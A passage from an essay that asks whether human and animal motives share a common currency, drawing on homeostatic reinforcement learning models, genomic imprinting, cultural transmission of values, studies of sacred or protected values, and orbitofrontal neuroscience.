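*D* = √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴),

where each *d* is the distance of one level from its set point. Fixing a level at 20 makes its distance 15, which adds 50,625 under the square root. If another level is 1 unit too low, correcting it then reduces *D* by only about 0.002. The network responsible for that need in the divided agent would still get a reward of 1. So on this formula the single network lost almost all its incentive to look after its other needs. A plain sum of squared distances would also have put every need on one scale, without causing this problem.

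The divided agent has no single reward to learn from, but it too has a common currency. It adds up the estimates from its four networks, so their units have to be comparable, as with the scores of Marks and Company. Dulberg and colleagues made them comparable by giving every need the same set point and reward formula. In an animal, selection or learning would have to make the units comparable.

Adding up separate estimates can also go wrong, because each learner may value a move as though it alone will choose the next one. Suppose the student is standing in the hall. The library is worth 1 to Marks and nothing to Company, the party is worth 1 to Company and nothing to Marks, and a minute's delay cuts any reward by a tenth. Marks values staying at 0.9 because it assumes she will go to the library in a minute, and Company values staying at 0.9 because it assumes she will go to the party. Staying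 therefore scores 1.8, while the library and the party score 1 each. The same is true a minute later, so she never leaves the hall. A single learner would value staying at only 0.9, because she can't go to both places.

Other work supports the idea of separate drives without showing that a single learner must fail. In *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration*, competing drives kept a simulated agent's needs in balance over 50 runs, even as the area with the best temperature shrank to a thin strip. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* found that specialised modules helped an agent to cope with new versions of a navigation task, but stressed that no design helps with every task. (Those modules had different functions, not different needs.)

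Dividing the work also reduces the computation needed for planning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, explain that this computation grows with the square of the number of situations a learner has to distinguish. Three separate problems with ten situations each have 1,000 combinations, so the computation for a joint planner is proportional to 1,000², or a million. For three separate planners, it is proportional to only 3 × 10², or 300. Zhang and colleagues applied a model of this kind to 25 students who walked through a virtual room, following a path, collecting targets and avoiding obstacles. This model, too, treated the tasks separately, each with its own reward and discount rate, and then added their values into one sum. It predicted the students' routes with high accuracy.

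A single learner can also do well. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal to forage for two nutrients. Its reward was a single number, based mainly on how far its nutrient levels were from their set points. They compared its eating with the ways in which real animals compromise when they have only one, unbalanced food. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of protein and carbohydrate, but its food contains twice as much carbohydrate as protein. Biologists have described three patterns:

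- **Closest distance.** The animal gets as near to the target as it can, in a straight line on a graph of the two nutrients. It eats 6 units of protein and 12 of carbohydrate.
- **Equal distance.** It misses both targets by the same amount, with about 6.7 units of protein and 13.3 of carbohydrate.
- **No interaction.** It gets one nutrient right and ignores the other. If protein is the one that counts, it eats 10 units of protein and 20 of carbohydrate.

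Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns with the same reward formula by changing only the simulated animal's metabolism. In the equal-distance case, for example, the animal's body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other. Changing the weights on the two nutrients also altered the animal's long-term diet. So an observer who saw two animals balance the nutrients differently couldn't conclude that their motives had different weights, because the animals might differ only in their bodies.

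### When genes have different interests

The argument so far assumes that each animal has one fitness to maximise. That is roughly true for most genes, but Haig's *Genomic Imprinting* describes cases in which "different agents within the self have different fitness functions". The agents are sets of genes, and their fitness functions differ because relatives on one side of a family may share only the genes inherited from that side.

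The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have said that he would give his life for more than two brothers or more than eight cousins. A brother has a one in two chance of sharing any given gene with him, and a cousin a one in eight chance, so on average the sacrifice would save more copies of the gene than it lost. Haig asks whether Haldane should do the same for three half-brothers on his mother's side. For a gene picked at random, the answer is no, because he would save three quarters of a copy on average and lose a whole one. But a gene from his mother has a one in two chance of being in each half-brother, so the sacrifice would save one and a half copies on average. It would save no copies of a gene from his father, because the half-brothers aren't related to his father.

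This can make a practical difference because some genes have different effects depending on which parent they came from. In genomic imprinting, molecular marks added to the DNA in the mother's ovaries or the father's testes affect how active a gene is in the child, and the child's body resets the marks before passing the gene on. Selection can then favour one effect for a gene when it comes from the mother and another when it comes from the father.

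There is good evidence that imprinting affects growth. Spurrett's *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* describes experiments on mouse embryos that contained some cells with genes only from mothers or only from fathers. Extra father-derived cells produced larger bodies and smaller brains, and extra mother-derived cells did the opposite. The theory predicts the larger bodies, because a father's genes have less stake in any offspring the mother may later have with other males. Mother-derived cells were common in the cortex, and father-derived cells were common in parts of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain.

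The pattern of cells in the mouse brain doesn't by itself show that a mother's self in the cortex is fighting a father's self lower down, although Trivers, another evolutionary biologist, has written that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Spurrett cautions that we can't infer which side's interests a region serves without a theory of what each side would gain from it. Haig has argued that choices feel effortful because the mind has no common currency for its options. But effort is weak evidence for that, since it can also be hard to choose between two options that are nearly equal on a single scale.

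Spurrett rejects the idea that conflict between genes predicts inconsistency in a person, and an example from Haig helps to show why. Bob can help his half-sibling Maddy, who has the same mother. If he does, he loses *C* in fitness and she gains *B*. Selection on the genes he inherited from his mother favours helping whenever *B* is more than 2*C*, while selection on those from his father never favours it. Suppose the two influences on his developing brain leave him valuing a gain to Maddy at 0.3 of the same gain to himself. He will then help when she gains 4 and he loses 1, because 0.3 × 4 is more than 1, but not when she gains only 3. He can follow this rule all his life without contradicting himself, and his choices fit one utility function, although it is a compromise that is not best for either set of genes.

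Conflict between genes is therefore a bigger problem for the fitness claim than for the choice claim. In *Genetic dissent and individual compromise*, Haig treats an organism as an arbiter between competing genetic interests, so it can be well adapted without maximising anything. Spurrett also doubts that the brain contains agents that represent the two sides. He thinks it more plausible that genes act through the brain's existing division of labour. For example, if a stronger appetite in infancy helped a father's genes at the mother's expense, those genes could strengthen the systems that control appetite, and those systems would still represent only food.

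Even then, the theory applies only where a choice affects the two sides of the family differently. It might help explain why the student finds it hard to decide how much to do for a half-sister. It explains little about her choice between the essay and the party, unless one of them matters more to her mother's relatives than to her father's.

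## How does culture set the weights, and can they clash with inherited ones?

If the student learned from parents, teachers and friends to want good marks, then culture helped set how much marks count against sleep and company. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala says that evolution and culture both set weights that serve genetic fitness. The claim is doubtful for culture, because people often acquire values in ways that have little to do with how many children they will have.

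### Learning what to want

In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) divide what a person needs to make a decision into two parts. One is knowledge of what leads to what, for example that opening the fridge will probably produce a chocolate bar. The other is a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is in itself, say 10 for the chocolate and 0 for standing in the kitchen. Evolution sets some of these numbers, including those for food, water and pain. People acquire the rest through conditioned reinforcement or imitation.

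In conditioned reinforcement, something neutral becomes rewarding because it regularly comes before a reward. Rigoli and Lennon cite an experiment in which rats repeatedly saw a visual cue just before they got sugar water. The experimenters then put the rats off the sugar water by pairing it with a drug that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to see the cue, even though no sugar water followed. If they had wanted the cue only as a means to the sugar water, they should have lost interest in it. Children can acquire values similarly, by watching other children get the reward.

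Imitation works without any reward of this kind. In another experiment, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. The discs improved their performance only after they had watched other children receiving them. People are more likely to imitate somebody who resembles them, has high status or is good at the task. Rigoli and Lennon suspect that medieval French serfs mostly copied other serfs because nobles, despite their high status, seemed too different.

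When a society changes, conditioned reinforcement shifts people's values to fit the new conditions, while imitation preserves the old ones. A serf whose lord punishes disobedience may come to value obedience for its own sake, but if the punishments stop, the next generation has less reason to learn that value. Some historians think that the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population, strengthened the surviving peasants' bargaining position and led them to want freedom. Imitation slows such changes because most of the people available to copy still hold the old values. It can also preserve a taboo long after the taboo has stopped benefiting anyone. Rigoli and Lennon speculate that when new machines reached the English textile industry, a few employers learned from experience to value innovation, while most went on copying one another's respect for tradition. These cases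 illustrate the theory but don't test it.

### Values that spread by their own rules

According to dual inheritance theory, people inherit culture as well as genes, and cultural traits spread by their own rules. For example, people copy the majority, those with prestige, or whoever seems to be doing best. Natural selection may well have favoured these habits because they usually helped, but someone who copies the majority doesn't check whether each trait is good for fitness.

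Suppose 60% of adults hold a certain value, and each child picks three adults at random and adopts whatever most of them think. The chance that at least two of the three hold the value is

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648,

so about 65% of the next generation will hold it. After five generations the figure is about 97%. The calculation leaves out how many children the adults have. If people with this value had half as many children as everybody else, it would spread just as fast, because children learn it from adults who needn't be their parents. A gene with the same effect would soon disappear. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped to found the theory, have studied how traits that lower fitness, such as celibacy, can evolve culturally.

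A learner who copies successful people needs some way to recognise success. Hong and Henrich, in *Evolving payoff currencies through the construction of causal theories*, use hunting as an example. How much meat a hunter brings home depends heavily on luck, so a beginner who copies the arrows of whoever brought home the most may be copying somebody lucky. It may be better to copy the hunter with the best aim. Hong and Henrich call aim a "payoff currency", meaning a standard for deciding whom to copy, not a scale that covers all of a person's motives. In their simulation of 1,000 hunters, when luck mattered a great deal, learners with the right standards found the best arrow length in about three generations, while those who went by the amount of meat took about 300.

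In the simulation, judging arrows by the wrong standard did lasting harm. An arrow of length *x* adds *x*(1 − *x*) to the catch, so the best length is 0.5, which adds 0.25. If the hunters judge arrows by speed instead of accuracy and maximise *x*(0.6 − *x*), they settle on a length of 0.3, which adds only 0.21. Everyone then agrees on a slightly bad arrow, and people may eventually forget why they valued speed.

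Culture often serves fitness. Many Fijian food taboos, for example, protect pregnant women from toxins in seafood, though the people who follow them often can't give this reason. But culture isn't guaranteed to serve fitness, so Sotala's claim that the weights maximise fitness needs separate evidence for each value that culture supplies.

### Can separately set weights share a scale?

One could go further and argue that weights with such different origins can't form a common currency at all:

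1. A person's weights come from two or more processes, such as natural selection, conditioned reinforcement and imitation.
2. Each process tunes the weights to a different standard.
3. Nothing is bound to reconcile the results.

If all three premises are true, the argument goes, a person may have no single scale for comparing inherited motives with acquired ones.

The first premise is true only if culture gives people new ends as well as new means. Rigoli and Lennon imagine someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut. He may have come to like the haircut for itself, or he may only want people to admire him, in which case the haircut's weight comes from an older desire for status. They say nobody yet knows how often copying prestigious people creates new ends. Likewise, if the student wants good marks only to please her parents, culture has taught her a means. If she would want good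 marks even if nobody else ever found out about them, that desire has a weight of its own. The rat experiment is good evidence that animals can acquire new ends. The disc experiment is weaker evidence, because the children might have concluded that the discs were useful for something.

The second premise is exaggerated when applied to conditioned reinforcement, which attaches value to things that have led to innate rewards, and those rewards are themselves proxies for fitness. Rigoli and Lennon think imitation is also useful on the whole, because it stops a group from hastily abandoning values that have worked and helps its members cooperate. But in the example with three adults, the children's values depended only on popularity. Cultural and inherited standards differ enough to clash, as when a monk's vow of celibacy conflicts with his sexual desire.

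The third premise conflates agreement about what a person should want with measurement on a common scale. Nothing makes the processes agree, but a common scale requires only that their results come in the same units. A village shop may get its price for eggs from a farmer and its price for stamps from the post office. Even though the two never consult each other, a customer can work out how many stamps cost as much as a box of eggs.

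Rigoli and Lennon's reward function, like the shop's price list, contains a number for every outcome, wherever the number came from. Suppose the monk's desire has a strength of 6 and his vow a strength of 9. He keeps the vow, though not happily. If his order falls into disrepute and the vow's strength drops to 5, he leaves. Culture and biology do clash here, but at every stage he compares them on one scale, with one exchange rate.

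This reply is the strongest because the defender of a common currency can accept nearly everything about the weights' separate origins. But it shows only that separately set weights can share a scale. Rigoli and Lennon borrow the single reward function from computer science and engineering to describe decisions, and they don't test whether people have one. Whether the brain turns both kinds of value into one reward signal is a question for neuroscience.

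The argument from separate origins could still succeed if culture sometimes gave people something other than a fixed weight. It might give the student a rule that applies whatever the stakes, or a desire for good marks that matters a lot among studious friends and not at all at home.

### Does culture also set the units?

*Intraspecific economics* (Schulz, 2025) considers the similar problem of comparing utilities between people. Some philosophers have argued that these should be comparable because all humans belong to one species. Human livers work in much the same way, so perhaps human wanting does too. Schulz thinks culture weakens this argument, because people learn what to want from those around them and may also learn how intensely to want it. Somebody who grows up with Stoic lectures on restraint may come to value things on a flatter scale than somebody who grows up with the story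 of Jacob, who tore his clothes in grief and refused to be comforted. The comparison with livers also assumes one best way for wanting to work, when several might work equally well.

Schulz's simulation shows how a scale could spread without being useful. Ten families settle in a new place, each with a randomly assigned farming method and utility scale, numbered out of 100. The family with the best farming method supplies the society's founding myth, which recommends both its method and its scale. Each later generation moves towards the myth. If each generation closes half the gap between its scale and the myth's, two families that start 80 points apart will be 10 points apart after three generations, ignoring small random changes. One simulated society ended up with scales between 70 and 80, and another between 25 and 35. The scales had no effect on anyone's success, but they spread because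 the same myth contained good farming advice.

Schulz concludes that comparing how strongly different people want things may sometimes be possible within a culture and is harder across cultures. But the simulation assumes that people learn how strongly to want things, and Schulz grants that they might learn only how to express the strength of their wants.

Part of this applies to the motives inside one person. If the student's desire for marks came from her school, we can't assume that natural selection calibrated it against her desire for company. Schulz's mechanism could also spread a lopsided set of weights, if people learned from the same myth both to farm well and to care too much about honour.

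But the scales in the simulation can vary freely only because they have no effect on behaviour. Multiplying all of the student's utilities by ten wouldn't change her choices, but if we multiplied only those that belong to Marks, she might never go to another party. She can notice the effects of unbalanced weights, her friends can complain about them and selection can act on them. Her choices are also evidence of how she trades marks against company, but not of whether she wants a party more than her friend does. Schulz points out that if values had no common scale within individuals, they wouldn't be comparable across individuals either. The reverse doesn't follow, because two people might each have a common scale even if nobody could compare one person's scale with the other's.

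### Values that people refuse to trade

Culture seems to supply rules as well as weights. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people refuse to trade against others, especially against money. They proposed that these values come from rules about actions, not from concern about the results. Across five studies, people who refused to trade a value also tended to:

- treat the amount of damage as irrelevant
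- care about their own part in it in particular
- regard the matter as a moral obligation
- get angry at the thought of a trade
- deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade was necessary

The pattern held even when participants couldn't tell the experimenters which values they were answering about, so they can't simply have been showing off their principles.

A rule like this doesn't have to make anyone's preferences inconsistent. Someone could put land first and use money only to break ties. Her ranking would be complete and transitive, but no sum of money would make up for any loss of land, so she would have no exchange rate between them. Offering her money should then make no difference, but for some people it makes things worse.

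In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All the participants opposed the compromises in these deals. The researchers classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees as moral absolutists, because they also held that no benefit to their people could ever justify such a compromise.

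The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version was that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no Palestinian refugees. The second version added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession was largely symbolic, since the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

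Material benefits made settlers and students who weren't absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, as an economist would expect, but made absolutists in all three groups angrier and more supportive of violence. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell to about a quarter of what they were under the basic deal, and among absolutist students, the odds of intense anger roughly halved. The concessions didn't seem to make anyone more confident that a deal would work.

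These results don't fit a scale that simply adds up land and money, because on that scale the same deal with an extra $100 billion should be worth more. We could keep a single scale by saying that a payment turns a concession into a sale, and that selling sacred land is worse than giving it up. This explanation is testable, because it predicts that people should accept an apology or a symbolic sacrifice more readily than cash. But in one of the experiments with settlers, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war, which is difficult to see as a bribe, and it also hardened the absolutists' opposition.

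The experiment also doesn't show which deal the absolutists would choose. Each saw only one version, and the researchers measured anger and support for violence. A settler might be more insulted by the paid deal and still choose it over the unpaid one if those were the only two options.

In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) asked 43 adults to choose between opposite statements about themselves, on subjects ranging from Coke and Pepsi to whether they were willing to kill an innocent person. The participants could then sell any of their answers for up to $100 in real money by signing a document that stated the opposite. On average they put a price on 59% of their answers, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. Six to 14 months later, 28 of them faced the same choices again, and 96% of the values they had refused to sell were unchanged. They explained 73% of the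 values they had refused to sell by right and wrong, compared with 28% of those they had priced. Brain scans linked the refusals to areas that help people retrieve rules.

That is fair evidence that people think differently about the values they won't sell. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show these values have no price, because someone who refuses $100 might accept $100,000. The participants were also asked only to sell a signature, not to kill anyone.

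### How firm are the refusals?

If a value had infinite weight, even a tiny risk to it would outweigh any finite benefit, because a ten-millionth of infinity is still infinite. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested this by asking 49 people whether they would approve a new kind of wheat. The possible benefits included less child malnutrition, and the possible harms included deaths from allergic reactions and the extinction of wild species. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. A value counted as protected if the person had said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm at all, or was unacceptable even then.

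| Chance of harm | Value not protected | Value protected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with protected values were much stricter, but they responded to the odds, as we would expect if those values had a large but finite weight. Baron and Leshner point out that these people may have been treating a chance of one in ten million as zero. That wouldn't easily explain another of the pair's experiments, with 52 people, in which the amount of harm also affected how often people accepted violations of their protected values.

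Protected values can also give way when people think about them for longer. Baron and Leshner, who describe these values as "strong opinions, weakly held", ran an experiment with 63 people in which they asked some participants to think of benefits that might justify breaking half the rules on a list. The share of those rules that participants treated as absolute fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other half hardly changed. In a further experiment, participants imagined having to cut one of two government programmes they had said deserved protection. In about two thirds of cases, they didn't think it immoral to sacrifice either one to save the other.

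That description may fit American students better than it fits settlers and refugees. Many of Baron and Leshner's participants were students answering questions about rainforests and dolphins, while Ginges and colleagues asked people about land they lived on or had lost. Even among the students, most protected values survived the challenge. The results are compatible if some refusals are slogans and others are commitments people have built their lives around.

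Berman and Kupor (2020) found another condition under which refusals bend. People often reject a harmful trade-off when they could avoid doing any harm at all. If they have to do some harm whatever they choose, they become much more willing to do greater harm for a greater benefit. This looks like a rule that simply lapses once it is impossible to keep, but one utility function could produce the same behaviour. Suppose that doing any harm at all costs a person 10, that each unit of harm costs a further 1, and that each unit also brings a benefit worth 2. Then *h* units of harm are worth

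2*h* − *h* − 10 = *h* − 10.

One unit is worth −9 to her and five units are worth −5, so she avoids doing harm if she can, but prefers five units to one if she can't. She looks like somebody with an absolute rule until the offer exceeds ten units. She would accept 12 units, which somebody with an absolute rule would still refuse. Experimenters can tell the two apart only by making very large offers, and Berns and colleagues stopped at $100.

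## Does the brain compare options on a single scale?

When somebody refuses to trade land for money, we can't tell from the refusal alone whether her brain values the two on separate scales or on a single scale where the offer counts as an insult. Neuroscientists have studied the brain to find out whether it has what Spurrett calls a proximal currency, a scale inside the agent that helps to produce its choices.

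### Sugar against electricity

Rats will work hard for electrical stimulation of certain parts of the brain, so researchers can offer them a reward with no taste, smell or nourishment. In *Competition and Summation Between Rewarding Effects of Sucrose and Lateral Hypothalamic Stimulation*, Conover and Shizgal (1994) made rats choose between a fixed reward, which included a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth, and a burst of stimulation whose strength varied from trial to trial. When the stimulation was weak, the rats took the sugar. When its frequency was raised, they chose the stimulation instead, as Shizgal (1997) reports in *Neural basis of utility estimation*.

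A rat could do that with a crude rule, such as taking the sugar unless the stimulation is strong. Combining the two rewards is a better test. Suppose a rat is indifferent between the sugar and 10 units of stimulation, and is then offered both together. If it adds the two rewards, it should give up the pair only for about 20 units of stimulation alone. If it considers only the better reward, it should give up the pair for slightly more than 10. The actual rats behaved more as if they were adding the rewards.

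Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, also used the rats' bodily needs to work out where the signals from the two rewards converge. Depriving a rat of sodium, or putting an energy-rich solution into its gut, changed how rewarding it found tastes but had little effect on how rewarding it found the stimulation. They concluded that bodily needs adjust the worth of a taste before the brain converts it into a common currency, and that the electrode adds its signal after the conversion. On this view, the stimulation mimics the worth of a food but not any particular food. They proposed that the currency is the total rate at which a group of neurons fires.

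Rats don't always trade stimulation against sugar so neatly. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) found that rats distinguished better between frequencies of stimulation than between numbers of sugar pellets. But when the rats chose between stimulation and pellets, they either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference. Perhaps even the strongest stimulation offered was worth no more to them than the sugar. And even if rats do add the value of sugar to that of stimulation, they may not add it to the value of safety or company.

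### Food, money and faces

Researchers scan people's brains while they look at goods or choose between them. The scanner measures changes in blood flow, a rough guide to neural activity. Two areas appear repeatedly in the results. One is the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia. The other is the lower part of the frontal lobes, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. Walasek and Brown report that activity in these areas reflects amounts of money, the pleasantness of tastes and smells, the attractiveness of faces and the beauty of natural scenes.

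Activity that rises with both money and faces could still follow two unrelated scales, so researchers also have to look at how people trade one for the other. Suppose Ann would pay 10 pence to glimpse an attractive face and Ben would pay 2 pence. If a region responds only to value, the face should produce as much activity in Ann as 10 pence does, and as much in Ben as 2 pence does. Walasek and Brown cite a study in which activity towards the back of the ventromedial area tracked people's exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

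Recordings from monkeys are more precise, because they pick up single neurons. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes three groups of cells that look like the input and output of a decision, found in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. Some fire according to the value of one of the offers, some according to which juice the monkey chooses, and some according to the value of the chosen offer.

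Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that such correlations exist but doubt that the neurons are computing value. Valuable things attract attention and prompt more vigorous movement, so neurons involved in attention or movement will seem to track value. Also, in an early study, the response to a juice was low when the alternative was better and high when the alternative was worse. A response that depends on the alternative is of little use for comparing options from different choices. A later study found responses that depended less on the alternative, but Hayden and Niv think most of the evidence favours relative responses.

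Neurons can also appear to encode value by chance. Most orbitofrontal neurons show no relation to value, and among the rest, activity rises with value in some and falls in others. Suppose each neuron responds differently to three juices, regardless of their value to the monkey. Its responses can fall in six possible orders, two of which match the monkey's ranking, either forwards or backwards. A third of the neurons would then appear to encode value. With four juices, only two of 24 orders match, or a twelfth, so experiments with more options are less prone to this error.

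Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons really represent amounts of value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce about the same activity as a single offer of 0.10 ml, even if the animal has never seen that combination. Conover and Shizgal's rats passed a similar test of behaviour, but in 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried the test on neurons.

### How else could it work?

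Another argument for a common currency does not rely on brain recordings. Chandra Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls it the "How else?" argument. People trade off so many kinds of goods that storing each trade-off separately would be unmanageable.

Suppose the student cares about 20 kinds of thing. She would need 190 exchange rates to cover every pair, but only 20 values on a single scale. If each thing came in 10 amounts and she stored a preference for every pair of amounts, she would need 19,900 preferences. If parties stopped being fun, she would have to update only one value on a single scale, but 19 separate exchange rates.

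That is a good reason for a brain to have a common currency, but it assumes that the brain must be ready for every comparison, which Hayden and Niv doubt. Someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't need to assign a value to either, because she'll want the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has to get somewhere. If two options are nearly equal, she can pick at random or repeat her last choice. They also point out that people spend a long time comparing brands of tuna to save less money than their time is worth, which would be odd if the brain routinely measured time and money in the same units.

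Simple rules can handle harder choices. Under the priority heuristic, a person looking for a flat starts with the feature she cares about most, say the rent. If one flat is sufficiently cheaper than the others, she takes it. Otherwise she moves on to the next feature. She never adds rent, size and location together. When laboratory studies let people choose what to look at, people tend to compare all the options on one feature before turning to the next. This pattern fits such rules better than it fits working out a total for each option.

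Honeybees also choose a new hive without computing a total value for each site. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and not very well. Scouts that like a site advertise it, recruits join them, and the site with the fastest-growing following usually wins. If you recorded the scouts' signals, they would correlate with the quality of the sites, even though no bee had worked out what any site was worth. Hayden and Niv suspect that some of the brain's "value signals" are like this.

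### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn which action to take without learning the value of each action. One algorithm that does this has two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic learns how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole. The actor stores a tendency to take each action.

In their example, an animal has four possible actions, which yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. At first it tries all four equally often, so the critic's prediction settles at the average, 2.25 drops. The first action then falls short of the prediction by 1.25 drops and the second by 0.25, while the third and fourth exceed it by 0.75. The actor becomes more likely to repeat the actions that exceeded the prediction and less likely to repeat the others. As the animal improves, the prediction rises towards 3 drops, and the second action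 falls further short of it. Chance differences in experience also favour one of the two best actions over the other, until the animal takes only that one. The actor's four tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0.

The animal now behaves perfectly, but its tendencies contain no information about how the other actions compare. If somebody blocked the third action, an animal that had stored values would switch at once to the fourth, while this one would have to start experimenting again.

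Hayden and Niv cite some evidence that people learn in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. An option that sometimes brings a reward is worth more than one that sometimes brings a punishment, but people tended to choose the punishing one, which they had learned to favour over its partner. People would make the same mistake if they had learned each option's value only relative to the other option in its pair. But such relative values aren't a common currency, because they can't be used to compare options from different pairs.

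### Rival systems, and two kinds of reward

The brain also seems to have several ways of choosing. A Pavlovian system produces fixed responses to signals of food or danger, a habit system repeats what has worked before, and a planning system uses a model of the world to predict the results of each action. These systems are probably the closest things in neuroscience to subagents, and it isn't obvious that they share any units.

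Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, describe signals related to value in many parts of the brain, including those that deal mainly with vision or movement. Some of these signals may direct attention or strengthen a movement, while others may belong to separate decision-making systems. In a monkey study and a rat study, the ventral striatum carried information about value earlier than the frontal regions did. Nobody knew whether the different signals had to agree. If they can disagree, something must determine which one prevails, and a person might rank the same two options differently depending on the result.

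Reward may also have more than one part. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something, which is being motivated to get it, from liking it, which is enjoying it. The two usually occur together, but not always. A person may keep reaching for a phone that no longer gives her any pleasure, or feel motivated to climb the stairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb.

This doesn't refute a common currency for choice, because wanting could have a single scale of its own. Hayden and Niv confine their argument to wanting, and Sripada defines value by its effect on decisions and leaves pleasure aside. But such a scale wouldn't measure pleasure. If the student's brain gave the party a higher value than the essay, we could predict that she would go, but not that she would enjoy it more than writing the essay.

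### Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex

Recordings and scans can show only that brain activity correlates with value. To test whether the activity contributes to choices, researchers have to change it, and experiments that did this in the orbitofrontal cortex have had conflicting results.

In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) taught six rats to choose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. The rats' preferences were stable, and transitive across pairs of flavours. A rat might, for example, be indifferent between one pellet of a flavour it liked and two of a flavour it liked less. The researchers then used light to silence the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex from just before each offer appeared until the rat chose.

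If that area supplied the flavours' values, silencing it should have pushed the rats towards treating every pellet alike, with an indifference point of one to one. Over 50 test sessions, the average indifference point stayed at about 1.65 to one whether the light was on or off, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The light did affect the same rats in another task, where it disrupted their behaviour when each reward took more work than the last. Gardner and colleagues had earlier silenced the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex and found no effect on these choices either.

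The results were different in mice. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of mice choosing between juices, and the choices became more erratic. The mice fell back on simpler habits, such as always licking on the same side or choosing the same juice as before.

Ballesta and colleagues applied a weak current to the same region in two monkeys. The monkeys saw an amount of one juice, then an amount of another, and then chose between them. The current came during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. It made choices less consistent only when it came during the second offer, and it didn't shift the average rate at which the monkeys traded one juice for the other.

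The timing matters because the monkeys had to value both offers but could compare them only when the second appeared. If the current had blurred the values, it should also have disrupted choices when applied during the first offer. The monkeys probably hadn't lost interest, since the current didn't slow them down or make them fail more trials. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex takes part in comparing values. In their earlier work, stronger currents biased the monkeys' choices, as though the values on offer had changed.

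The experiments may not conflict as much as they appear to. Gardner and colleagues think that several overlapping circuits support such choices, so the others could compensate if one were silenced. Adding noise to a working circuit could do more harm than silencing it, because its faulty signals could still disrupt the choice. That doesn't explain the mice, whose choices suffered when the region was silent. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced, and suggest that it represents how a task or environment works more generally. But the monkeys and mice had presumably tasted their juices before, so prior experience may not explain why the experiments differ.

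These studies provide little evidence about a currency for everything a person cares about, because choosing between apple and grape juice, or bacon and banana pellets, is very different from choosing between friendship and a degree. The monkey results are good evidence for an inner comparison of values, at least between drinks. The rat results are evidence against a single indispensable place for such comparisons, but they don't rule out a single scale.

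### Moving the currency

Sripada defends the common currency by allowing that it may operate at different times and between different things. On timing, the argument is that even an algorithm which learns tendencies instead of values needs a measure of how well each attempt went. It then strengthens or weakens its tendencies according to the total reward, which may combine food, safety and anything else that counts. An animal that learns this way therefore uses a common currency while it learns, even if it doesn't use one when it decides.

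Hayden and Niv grant that models of this kind presuppose a common currency for rewards, but add that the resulting choices needn't be consistent in the way economists require. Sripada goes further and holds that every reinforcement learning algorithm uses a common currency to compare options. The divided agents that Dulberg and colleagues built are hard to fit with this claim, because they used a common currency when deciding but not when learning, the reverse of what Sripada describes. An agent that learned each need separately and then followed a fixed order of priority would use no common currency at either stage.

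The second part of Sripada's defence is that the common currency could compare decision systems rather than options. Suppose the planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system recommends B without assigning it a value. The brain can't weigh a number directly against a recommendation, but it could compare how worthwhile each system is to follow, given how accurate it has been, how fast it is and how much effort it takes.

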